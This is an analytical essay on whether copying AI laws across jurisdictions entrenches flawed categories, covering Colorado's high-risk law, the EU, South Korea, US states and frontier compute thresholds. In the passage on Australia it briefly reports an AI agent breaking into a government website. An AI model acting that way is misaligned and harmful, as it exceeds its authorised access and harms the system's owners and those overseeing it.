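Colorado is the best counterexample to the idea that copying fixes early categories. In May 2024 it passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that closely resembled the EU's. The law would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

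In August 2025, legislators postponed the law to June 2026. In May 2026, before its duty of care had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices and on people's rights to correct data and ask for a human review.

Other states had started to copy Colorado. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Texas legislators began with a similar proposal but passed a much narrower law. Early copying therefore did not protect the category, probably because few companies had yet built their systems around it and many opposed it.

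The EU has kept its high-risk category, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties attached to it. South Korea, which Eichen describes as following the EU and Colorado, began applying its version in January 2026, before either of them. A government that copies a law early may therefore commit itself to a category that the governments it copied are still changing.

These examples are about rules for particular uses of AI, which affect thousands of companies. Frontier model laws affect far fewer companies, some of which supported the laws. The frontier categories may last longer because companies have less reason to fight them.

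### Would copying slow an upgrade or spread it?

Suppose five jurisdictions share a flawed definition, and each has a 30% chance of correcting it on its own within five years. If they act independently, the chance that all five correct it is only about 0.2%. If each one that doesn't correct it on its own has an 80% chance of copying one that does, the chance rises to about 42%. With only a 20% chance of copying, it is less than 2%.

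The outcome depends heavily on whether governments copy corrections as readily as they copy new laws. So far they have copied improvements mainly into laws that were still unfinished. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that Illinois generally chose the stronger version where California and New York differed. Illinois took whistleblower protections from California and higher penalties for repeat violations from New York, then added audits. Virginia has also ordered a study of independent verification. But California, whose law is the only one of the three already in force, has not adopted New York's 72-hour reporting deadline or Illinois's audits.

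A new duty or a second trigger in one large state can also improve safety across the country, but removing a bad category requires every state that uses it to act. Copying therefore seems more likely to leave governments with an outdated category, and extra rules around it, than to stop them from adding stronger duties.

Governments don't have to adopt a compute threshold just because it is familiar. President Trump's June 2026 order sets no compute threshold, and a Michigan bill would use developers' spending on computation instead.

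Australia will be the next test. ZDNet Korea reports that the Australian government plans to require independent assessments and incident reports from frontier developers, but has not yet decided which companies the law will cover. The government announced the plan after OpenAI told it in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. If Australia adopts the 10²⁶ threshold without explaining why that number suits it, it will be copying a number that Washington chose as a stopgap three years earlier.

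Changes to laws already in force would be stronger evidence. Researchers could list every correction that official advisers recommend, then compare how often legislators make those corrections to terms that several jurisdictions share, such as the 10²⁶ threshold, and to terms that differ, such as reporting deadlines. If legislators correct the shared terms much less often, even when the advice is equally strong, copying is probably making those terms harder to change. If one state corrects a shared term and most of the others follow within two or three years, copying has helped spread the correction.
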